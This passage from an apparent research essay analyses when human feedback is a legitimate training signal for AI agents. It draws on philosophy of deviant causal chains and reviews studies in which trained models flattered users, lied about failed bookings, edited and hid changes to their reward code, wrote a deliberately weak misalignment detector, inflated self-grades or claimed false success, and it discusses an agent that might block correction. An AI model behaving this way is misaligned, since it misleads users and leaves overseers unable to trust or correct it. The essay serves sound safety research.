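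*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares wider definitions of manipulation. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Flattery does this, but so do graphic pictures of the harm smoking causes, if the viewer already knows about it, and those pictures don't seem clearly manipulative. People can also manipulate with relevant truths, such as by telling someone about recent plane crashes to discourage them from flying. An agent that shows Mara only the merits of a report is doing something similar.

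Other definitions rely on covertness. In the version that Carroll and colleagues favour, an influence is manipulation only if the person is unaware of it. A person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. But Mara may notice the flattery, enjoy it and give the 9 anyway. By this definition the agent has persuaded her, even though it still learns nothing about the report from her 9.

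Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. A reader of an online post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues objected that, because anything can appeal to somebody's biases, nobody can tell covert influences from open ones without relying on personal opinion or social norms.

A third group of definitions requires intent, which separates a systematic strategy from something a system did once by chance. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in an AI system, and that on one view a manipulator need only be reckless about how they get what they want. But as in the accidental fault, feedback can mislead without intent, for example if an agent's ordinary phrasing happens to flatter Mara.

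Carroll and colleagues also consider harm and incentives. Harm is hard to assess because people disagree about which influences are harmful. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of donors by relying on people's inertia. Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but a designer can change them, as when path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence Mara's mood.

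These definitions are mostly about whether the agent has wronged Mara, but a theory of feedback has to establish whether her score is fit to learn from. The definition based on bypassing reason is the most useful for that purpose, if we add that the reasons must be about the report and must not leave out its faults. One possible test, again an inference, is whether Mara would keep her score if she knew exactly how she had arrived at it. If she learned that praise had added three points, she would probably take them off, but she would leave them if a real merit had added them. If the agent had kept quiet about a fault, she would want to look at it before deciding.

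A bribed Mara would keep her 9, so the test works only if she is trying to apply the designer's standards. It also works only if those standards do not change.

### When the agent changes the standard

Suppose the agent convinces Mara that a graceful style matters more than evidence. The report is worth 6 by her old standard and 9 by her new one. She may know exactly how her view changed and approve, because she now judges the change by her new standard.

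In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in people who use AI systems. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. By then she approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

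In their model, the way a person evaluates things can change along with the rest of the world. Each situation s comes with a "cognitive state" θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both. The person's reward for it is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next situation, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. To add up rewards over time, somebody has to choose which θ to evaluate them with.

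Suppose Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him and changes his mind, and each one after that is worth +100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

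Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can prevent people from changing their minds |
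| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | It gives no credit for improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | It may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
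| Unambiguous desirability | Every one that the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

A system that ignores later changes in a person's preferences can still have an incentive to cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that goes by his initial evaluation will push him into poetry and keep him there, and so turn him into someone who dislikes what the system is doing.

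The last objective in the table allows a system to influence people only if every θ they could reach rates the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. Bob currently objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. The same rule could forbid a good teacher from changing a pupil's tastes if, by the pupil's current tastes, the result would be worse than no teaching.

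Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe a teacher or a conspiracy theorist, so we can't tell them apart by the mathematics alone. If we keep Bob's numbers and tell a different story about them, the influence can seem welcome. The researcher Nora Ammann, whose work they cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. The numbers show what Bob valued before and after, but not whether he could examine the arguments, hear the other side or change his mind back.

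Mara's case is simpler than Bob's in one way, because the designer has decided which standards she should apply, and so which evaluation is correct. If the agent talks her out of that evaluation, her new scores are inaccurate, even if they are sincere. There is no such outside standard when people rate an assistant that exists to serve them.

The designer may still want to learn from a good argument about style. Mara could score the current report by the old standard and pass the argument to the designer, who can change the standard for later reports. The agent then gains nothing on this report by persuading her. It could still gain on later ones, so the designer needs to hear from someone other than the agent before changing the standard.

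### Training on people's approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a language model is trained on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

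The experiments used four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, the model encouraged drug use when users wanted it to. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them. It left out the drawbacks of risky choices when users asked for advice, and it agreed strongly with extreme political opinions.

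In the therapy chats, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could give good ratings to harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter that catches lies may miss this, because a question about the weather can be reasonable.

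The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people reward such behaviour. They also say that paid graders should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about who will grade it and can use only tricks that work on average. An agent that writes for Mara every day, however, can learn what she in particular likes to hear.

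In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the fault lay in what the ratings rewarded. Nobody had interfered with the ratings before they reached training.

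### Open and covert influence on opinions

If covertness made influence dangerous, designers should worry most about influence that people don't notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that tested covert and open influence on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

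The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, so the amounts of argument were not equal. Still, the comparison shows that open influence can have a much larger effect than covert influence. A definition based on covertness would cover only the weaker influence here.

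The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Graders don't have this protection, because their job is to read whatever the agent submits. If a report openly argues for a high score, Mara will read that argument.

The effects of open persuasion fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effects had fallen to 1.9 and 0.4 points. This fading offers little protection if Mara enters her score straight after reading. But the designer could check for persuasion by asking her to regrade a sample of old reports without the agent's comments and seeing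 whether the scores fall.

People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as the best time of day to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade something whose opinions seemed fixed. A grader who knows that an agent wrote the report might make the same mistake, although grading is a different task.

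We also can't rely on graders to tell when an argument has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in both directions. People who heard it argue for the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard it argue against. So Mara's feeling that the agent has taught her something is weak evidence that it has.

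In the same experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Restricting an agent to true statements about its report would therefore remove some of the worst influence on Mara, but the agent could still selectively praise the report's real merits.

Whether a warning works depends on its content. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made the messages no less persuasive. But telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion by at least 2 percentage points on each of the 60 British policy issues tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). This kind of warning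 may also lead Mara to discount a real merit along with the flattery.

A more specific warning would point out what is wrong with the agent's argument. Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss giving the evaluator a helper, another AI system that might notice an error in a convincing summary or warn of an attempt at manipulation. The agent would still benefit from misleading Mara, and now also from misleading the helper. The two systems might even cooperate against her. Mara's judgement would also depend on the helper, so the designer would have to ask, as we did of the agent, whether the helper would point out a merit as readily as a fault.

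## Whether the right way can be defined at all

Every criterion so far has left something to judgement. This would not have surprised Davidson, who thought that nobody could replace the phrase "in the right way" with an exact description. Keil calls this view "Davidson's defeatism" and defends it.

### Davidson's argument

As Keil presents it, the argument has five steps:

1. Suppose we could list conditions that exclude every deviant chain, without falling back on "in the right way".
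2. Whenever those conditions held, there would always be an intentional action of a certain type.
3. This would be a strict causal law (one without exceptions) linking beliefs and desires to behaviour.
4. There are no strict laws linking mind and behaviour.
5. So we can't make the list.

The third step reflects Davidson's view that we speak of causes only when we lack detailed laws. With the full list of conditions, we could say that the action occurs whenever they hold, without mentioning causes.

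The argument depends most on its fourth step. Davidson held that we can attribute a belief or desire to someone only as part of a whole pattern of attitudes that makes reasonable sense. Physical laws involve no such standard. Also, more things can interfere between an attitude and an action than anyone could list. Davidson thought that a law that did list them all would no longer be about beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

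One can object that a definition is not a law of this kind. We can define sunburn as a burn caused by the sun without knowing any law about who will burn. Similarly, Bishop's sensitivity condition classifies movements after they happen and doesn't predict them. A defender of Davidson could answer that even such a definition implies a statement without exceptions, that every movement with this sort of history is intentional. But that statement would be true because of what "intentional" means, and it isn't clear that the fourth step rules out truths of that kind. The argument is therefore most convincing against someone who hopes to list conditions that hold before an action and guarantee it.

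Applying the argument to feedback is an inference, and the argument fits some parts of the channel better than others. Its fourth step is about minds, and a filing program has none. A designer can require that the number in the file equal the number Mara entered, and can check every entry. No comparable rule captures what it is for Mara to give a 9 because the report merits it. For that part of the channel, a designer may have to accept a rule with exceptions. Such a rule would be good enough for many purposes, but training tends to reinforce behavior that exploits the exceptions.

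### A separate criterion for each kind of action

Perhaps we can say what is wrong in each case without a general rule. Tännsjö (2009) took this view in *On deviant causal chains*, a reply to Markus Schlosser. Schlosser had proposed that an intention must cause an action in virtue of its content (what it is an intention to do). On his account, the climber's intention fails this test because it works through nervousness, which has no content of its own.

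Tännsjö objected that when someone kicks a ball, many of their leg movements don't respond to the content of their wish to kick it. He concluded that every type of action has its own criteria. Letting go of a rope intentionally requires control of one's hands. Kicking a ball has different criteria, and so does bending a shot as David Beckham did.

Schlosser replies in *Bending it Like Beckham* that the leg movements are parts of the kick, not intermediate causes of it, so they aren't a counterexample. He also points out that Tännsjö never states the separate criteria. Tännsjö says only that we have "a clear enough feel" for what each action requires, which doesn't tell us how to judge an unfamiliar case.

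Di Nucci also objects to Schlosser's general criterion. He argues that the content of the climber's intention does help to explain why the climber's hand opens, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. Schlosser therefore needs to say which kind of dependence on content is the right one, and that is close to the original problem.

For feedback, separate criteria are more promising because a designer can write some of them down. For example, the filing program must copy the number exactly, and the number Mara enters must be the one she chose. Her judgement may be a point too high or too low, but it must rest on the report. The last criterion is still vague, and an agent may find a type of route that isn't on the list. To decide how to treat it, the designer needs some idea of what the criteria are for.

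### Starting from control

Di Nucci proposes that we stop trying to repair the causal theory and define action by control instead. He borrows the idea of "guidance" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1978 described a driver coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction and does nothing, but the car still moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready to intervene and could do so effectively. Guidance depends on the driver's relation to the movement while it happens, whatever caused it.

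Mele objects that this brings the causal theory back. Drivers can be satisfied with the car's speed only if they have some desire or intention about it, and it is natural to say that this desire or intention is why they coast. Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that the driver could have an intention to coast. Perhaps the driver just intends to get home, and coasting doesn't interfere with that.

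Di Nucci argues that a detailed plan can't replace control. He imagines that Ian shoots at Jen after planning the bullet's exact path. Halfway there, an invisible superhero grabs the bullet and steers it along that path. Everything goes as Ian planned, but Di Nucci says that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. If the superhero had only stood by, ready to intervene, both might have had guidance. This resembles Le Catt's answer to Lewis about the idle censor, since a second person's readiness to act need not cancel what the first person does.

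The marksman's bullet is still a problem for this account. Di Nucci says that a killer must control the bullet, so "control" has to include aiming well before firing. Control then begins to look like the reliability that Shepherd requires. Di Nucci doesn't offer a full theory of guidance, though he suggests that one might explain it through a person's dispositions to intervene.

Unlike a causal theorist, a designer can take control for granted, and so could require that somebody be ready and able to correct the scores. The honest agent that grades its own reports would meet this condition if the designer kept checking samples. A channel with an unnoticed bug would not, however willing the designer was to fix it. Under this condition, if an agent prevented the designer from correcting any future score, the channel would become illegitimate at once, even if every score in the file were still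 accurate.

### Explaining action without causes

Other philosophers, following G. E. M. Anscombe, deny that an action's causes make it intentional. They emphasize instead the knowledge people have of what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. A man working a pump can say that he is moving his arm to fill a cistern, and this understanding ties his movements together into one action with a purpose. The climber has no such understanding of his slackening grip, so these theories don't count the slackening as an action.

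Paul (2011) argues in *Deviant Formal Causation* that this approach avoids one kind of deviance but introduces another. She adapts an example from Anscombe in which two gardeners pump water into the cistern of a house. Both know that the water is poisoned and that the people inside will drink it. One wants to kill them to bring about a change of government, while the other doesn't care about them and only wants his wages. The two men make the same movements and know the same things about what they are doing. If knowledge determines which action each performs, both intentionally poison the household. Yet for the second man, the poisoning seems to be a foreseen side effect.

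Paul considers several ways to separate the gardeners:

- They would give different answers if asked why they were poisoning the household. But people can disown what they fully intended, so something must make the answers true.
- They reasoned differently. But both decided to pump while knowing about the poison, and leaving it out of the second man's reasoning assumes the distinction we want to explain.
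- They have different desires. But the second man strictly needs only that his employers believe he filled the cistern, so his desires don't even include filling it. He might also be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but would do nothing extra to cause them.

One could also accept that people intend everything they foresee, as the philosopher Henry Sidgwick did, but Paul thinks we need to distinguish intending from foreseeing when we assign blame.

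Paul's own solution treats an intention as a commitment rather than a kind of knowledge. If the household switches to bottled water, the first gardener will look for another way to poison them, but the second will not. The first man's commitment explains this difference by causing what he does, so Paul takes the example to support a causal theory. She accepts that some commitments are vague and that there may be no fact about whether a person is committed to a particular result.

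This doesn't solve the climber's problem, because a commitment can unnerve someone as easily as a desire can. Paul's argument shows only that giving up causes has drawbacks of its own. Giving them up is hardly an option for feedback, because training is a causal process and the designer has to decide which of its causes to allow.

### Specifying an intention afterwards

Keil agrees with Davidson that nobody can list the right conditions in advance, but thinks we can still say what a deviant chain deviates from. After seeing what the pigs have done, the gunman can truthfully say, "I didn't mean to do it like that!" Before he fired, he could only assume in a general way that things would go normally. Now that he knows which of the countless possible complications occurred, he can replace that assumption with a more specific intention. On Keil's view, the chain deviates from the course of events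 that would have matched that intention.

Keil insists that the gunman is specifying his old intention, not revising it. He did mean to kill the man, and would be lying if he denied it. A chain can also be deviant even if nobody ever finds out, for example if a bullet reached its victim by bouncing off a rock. Keil claims only that people can't identify such a chain until after the event.

What the gunman thinks afterwards can't have caused him to fire, so the causal theory, which relies only on causes, can't use it to rule out the case of the pigs.

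To limit what a person can claim afterwards, Keil adopts a test from the philosopher Christoph Lumer, who asks whether the person would have acted in the same way if they had known about the complication. Ginet's footballer would presumably have taken the same shot if he had known that the goalkeeper would brush the ball, so he scored intentionally. Although the person answers afterwards, Keil holds that their state of mind at the time of the action already settled the answer. The footballer would have given the same answer if someone who knew the future had asked him before he kicked the ball.

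The result of Lumer's test depends on how much we tell the person. If we tell the gunman only that he will miss and startle some pigs, he will aim more carefully. If we add that the pigs will trample his enemy to death, he may happily fire the same shot. By the test, he would then have killed the man intentionally, which is the verdict we wanted to avoid. The test can also classify an intentional act as unintentional. A footballer might have aimed a little wider had he known that the goalkeeper would touch the ball, but he still scored intentionally.

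The climber doesn't fit the test at all. He hadn't begun to do anything, so we can't ask whether he would have gone ahead.

### Whether the designer would endorse the route

We can infer a test for feedback from Lumer's question. Feedback would be legitimate if the designer would still want the agent to learn from it after being given a full and accurate account of how it came about. As with an appeal to function, the designer doesn't need to have thought of the route beforehand.

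The true overwrite raises the same problem as the gunman. A designer who learns that the agent filed a 9 for a report worth 9 may be glad to have the right number, just as the gunman may be glad of the pigs. It therefore seems better to ask whether the designer would want the agent to learn from every score that reached the file by the same route. The answer is probably no for an agent that writes its own scores without any checks, and yes for the engineer's replacement line.

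The test depends on the designer's interests. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that earns good ratings by making its user dependent on games. A company that profits from heavy use might learn exactly how those ratings came about and still want to train on them. Its endorsement would show that the feedback served the company, but not that the agent ought to learn from it. We could ask the user instead, but a user who has become dependent may approve too.

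Keil's argument also implies that the designer should answer after the event, when the route is known. Training may already have used the score by then, unless the designer holds scores back until someone has checked a sample. The designer's views may also have changed. To exclude such changes, we could follow Keil's reply about the footballer and ask what the designer would have said at the outset if someone had described the route. This protects the answer from later manipulation, but it also prevents the designer from using anything learned since.

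An agent could also influence the answer by controlling the description. It might report that it had "corrected a filing error" when it had overwritten a score, so someone other than the agent has to trace what happened. Nobody can observe what the designer would have said at the outset, so somebody has to predict it. If a trained model makes the prediction, that model's own feedback channel could be corrupt.

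Even when the test sorts cases correctly, it doesn't explain why the feedback is good or bad. The designer presumably rejects flattery because praise of Mara has no bearing on the report. The feedback is bad for that reason, not because the designer rejects it. If Davidson is right, however, a reliable way to sort cases may be the most we can expect.

### Domes around barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, the first author of the work on riggable learning, considers how to draw the line in advance. "Wireheading" originally meant stimulating a person's brain directly to produce pleasure, and AI researchers use it for an agent that takes control of its own reward.

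Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or makes the world's barometers give high readings. It also wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. But if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really rises. This would be a disaster, and not what anyone wanted, but Armstrong doesn't consider it wireheading.

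By his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the goal the channel is supposed to measure, so that the channel no longer measures that goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as the barometers and the air around them are compared with the atmosphere.

If the domes grow and merge, a single dome eventually encloses the Earth. Armstrong says that pumping air into this dome would not be wireheading, since it raises the pressure everywhere. No particular dome size marks the point where pumping in air stops being wireheading, so Armstrong concludes that some cases must be ambiguous.

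This doesn't defeat the definition. "Bald" has no exact boundary either, but we can still say who is clearly bald. A reader commenting on the post adds that the middle cases may rarely come up. One simple goal would lead an agent to build small domes, and another would lead it to build one enormous dome, but it's hard to think of a simple goal that would lead it to build medium-sized ones.

The comment seems right about an agent that nobody is trying to restrain. But a designer who penalises small domes gives the agent a reason to build the smallest dome that escapes the penalty. A vague definition is therefore more of a problem when we train an agent against it than when we only use it to describe what the agent did. One remedy is to set the threshold for the penalty well inside the clear cases of good behaviour, though this also penalises some harmless actions.

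The size of the channel can also be hard to judge. Armstrong doesn't think the agent that circled in the boat-racing game was wireheading, because hitting targets was much of what the game involved. In a richer game about building a city, circling for points would look much more like wireheading. Whether we call it that depends on what goal we attribute to the designer and how large we take that goal to be.

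Armstrong's definition does fairly well on the grading cases. Mara's opinion is a narrow channel compared with the quality of the report. Flattery makes her opinion a worse measure of quality, while pointing out a real merit makes it a better one. But only the last part of the definition, about whether the channel still measures the goal, separates these two cases, and that part is a tracking condition. Narrowness adds a way to tell tampering from other ways of satisfying a badly chosen goal.

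### Teaching an agent which feedback to trust

If designers can recognise bad feedback but can't define it, they could try to teach the distinction by example. One proposal starts from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements. Many simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as the system's beliefs. The proposal lets the trainer add any trader at any time, so the trainer can push back against anything the system has come to believe, for example by adding a trader that cancels another's bets.

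Feedback of this kind is "complete". In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback is partial because it consists only of rewards, which can't rule out the idea that whatever gets rewarded is good. With complete feedback, the trainer can tell the system directly that this idea is wrong.

The trainer can also give feedback about feedback. The system accepts all the feedback it has received, but it doesn't have to trust all the feedback it expects to receive. The trainer teaches it to give no weight to approval it would get by manipulating people. An agent trained this way could foresee that flattery would earn a 9 from Mara and not treat that 9 as a reason to flatter her. The proposal calls feedback that deserves this trust "legitimate" and requires the system to help keep feedback legitimate.

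This would let an agent learn a distinction that nobody can state. But the trainer can give feedback against manipulation only if they notice it. If part of the system already favours manipulating the trainer, and the manipulation leads the trainer to reinforce it, that part can gain influence. Under the proposal, complete feedback is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

It also leaves a dilemma open. Suppose Mara talks to a colleague and then plans to lower the agent's scores next week. The agent wrongly believes that the colleague manipulated her. If the agent gives no weight to illegitimate feedback, it has a reason to change itself now so that next week's correction has no effect. The designer then couldn't correct the agent when it misjudges legitimacy. If the agent instead gives full weight to all the feedback it expects, it doesn't resist the correction, but it gains by manipulating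 Mara into giving better scores.

A designer might try to avoid this problem by giving the agent two separate rules, one against manipulating people and another against blocking corrections, whatever it thinks of them. The agent would then have to accept some feedback that really was corrupt. That may be tolerable while people can still notice and repair the damage. The agent would also still need to know what counts as manipulation, so it would need good examples of it.

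### How steady people's verdicts are

People judge deviant chains partly by whether they disapprove of what the person was trying to do. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, gave each of 306 volunteers in the United States one of ten short stories. In half of the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a treasured vase. In the other half, Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Neither man is good with a rifle, and the shot goes wild, but the vase breaks anyway.

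The researchers wrote five versions of how this happens. In the mildest, the bullet bounces off a rock into the vase. In the second, it bounces into the tyre of a passing car. The car hits a post, which breaks off a branch, and the branch falls on the vase. The third adds a rolling log, a mousetrap and a startled squirrel that knocks the vase over. In the fourth, a dog chasing the squirrel knocks the vase over instead. In the fifth, a boy chasing the squirrel picks up the vase in frustration and throws it.

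Each person rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether it sounded right to say he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say he broke it intentionally. All three ratings fell as the chains became stranger. But people rated Sam's breaking of the vase as more intentional than Fred's, by an average of 1.74 points. The gap fell to 0.85 when the researchers adjusted for whether people thought the man had broken the vase at all. It fell to 0.24, too small to distinguish from zero, when they also adjusted for blame or credit.

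The difference in intentionality was clear in the first four versions but not in the last, where many people said that the boy broke the vase. With only about 30 people per story, this isn't good evidence that the difference had disappeared, and the overall analysis found no clear sign that the difference varied between versions.

Sousa and colleagues think people have two concepts of intentional action. The first requires only that the person had an intention and the result fulfilled it. As one participant wrote of Sam, "He intended to break the vase and succeeded." The second also requires the result to come about in the planned way. The researchers suggest that blame makes the first concept more prominent. Others think the wish to blame someone distorts people's judgement. The adjusted figures fit either explanation, since they don't establish whether people blamed Sam because they thought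 he acted intentionally or the other way round.

A bad motive doesn't always have this effect, since ratings were low for Alice's accidental killing of Bob. One difference is that Sam, unlike Alice, was already carrying out his plan when the accident happened.

The participants in these experiments did not judge feedback, so any lesson for training is an inference. Their ratings varied with how strange the causal chain was, and an agent could learn something from such ratings. But if people who label examples of feedback behave similarly, their judgment of a route may also depend on what they think of the agent's aim. They might condemn a harmless repair by an agent they distrust, or excuse an overwritten score because the report was good. The agent would then learn their likes and dislikes along with the distinction between good and bad routes.

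A designer could test whether motive affects labellers' verdicts by showing them the same route with different motives. If Sousa and colleagues are right about the two concepts, it should help to ask labellers separately whether the score was correct and whether it arrived by a route the designer would want to rely on. If blame distorts people's judgement, more precise questions may not be enough, and the designer would do better to hide the agent's motive and the score from the labellers.

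## How the criteria sort the behaviour of trained models

Several research teams have trained language models in settings where a model could earn a high score by questionable means. Different teams have called the resulting behaviour specification gaming, reward hacking, reward tampering, wireheading or alignment tampering. Their experiments provide a way to test the criteria on behaviour that nobody invented to suit a theory, although the researchers usually made it possible deliberately.

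### From flattery to an edited reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early study of this kind, in which researchers trained a model in a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. In the final setting, which the researchers never used for training, the model had access to a version of its own code and could raise its reward by editing the part that computes the reward.

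The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. Training away the flattery made tampering much rarer but did not stop it. Training the model to be harmless made no significant difference.

Anthropic uses "specification gaming" to mean satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit, and "reward tampering" to mean the form of it in which a model alters the training process itself. Everitt and colleagues define tampering differently, excluding the gaming of a badly written rule. Anthropic's study shows that specification gaming can lead to reward tampering, but only under conditions that favoured it. The researchers rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad to plan in.

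*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that the files the model edited also played no part in its actual training. The model tampered with a reward, but corrupted feedback did not change the model. The accidental fault is the reverse case, in which bad feedback reaches an agent that was only doing its task. A definition of tampering that required an effect on learning would exclude this model's behaviour.

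### Cheating on real coding tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used more realistic training. According to the writer Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either extra training documents or a prompt, and then trained it on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. They call it "reward hacking" when a model earns the reward for a coding task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

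When the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's code, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

Making sure that no hack would work helped, but removing examples of hacking from the training data did not. When hacks worked only half the time, the damage was roughly half as great. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

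For a theory of feedback, the most interesting remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The permission changes only the designer's stated attitude. A hack still earns the reward by the same route, and the score is just as poor a guide to the quality of the code, yet the model learns something different.

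This gives the designer's plan a role that plans do not have in the philosophers' cases. The gunman's plan is a standard for judging the pigs' role after the event. A designer's plan, if the model knows about it, is also one of the causes of what the model learns. But permitting a hack does not make it good feedback about programming. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody can tell a model that hacking is fine on crucial tasks. Mowshowitz adds that for many such tasks, people could not check afterwards whether the work was sound.

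### Models that set their own grades

The honest agent that files its own grades seemed unlikely to stay honest, because training would reward its lapses. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested something close to this. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

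- In "Control", the model answered and an external measure set its reward.
- In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade was its reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade control the reward.

A short proof explains why an ideal agent would inflate its grades. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most r on average (with r below 1), and the agent can always award itself a 1. Let γ, a number below 1, be the discount applied to each later step. An agent that always inflates earns

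1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the highest total possible. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most r for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. It therefore loses at least 1 − r. The proof concerns the best policy for the agent and does not guarantee that training will find it.

In the experiments, when Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external reward. Africa and Ting measure "grade inflation" as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, but for film reviews it was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right, so a model can cheat and learn the task at the same time.

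For summaries, "accuracy" measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. A model that rated a decent summary 0.7 would look overconfident even if a careful reader agreed with the rating. The gap of 0.37 between the Selfgrade and Honest conditions is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

Africa and Ting call the behaviour wireheading, which they define as manipulating the measurement process, and they treat it as one kind of reward hacking. This definition concerns how an action affects the reward. In their formal model, an action is "task-focused" if it affects the reward only by changing the state of the world. However, they measure the gap between a model's grade for itself and its actual accuracy, which an honest self-grader would not show.

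A designer might keep a self-grading agent's reports accurate by checking a sample of its work. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how a team led by Pin-Yu Chen studied this in one of four "vulnerability games". Models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right. When checks were infrequent, the models learned to claim success whether or not their answers were right.

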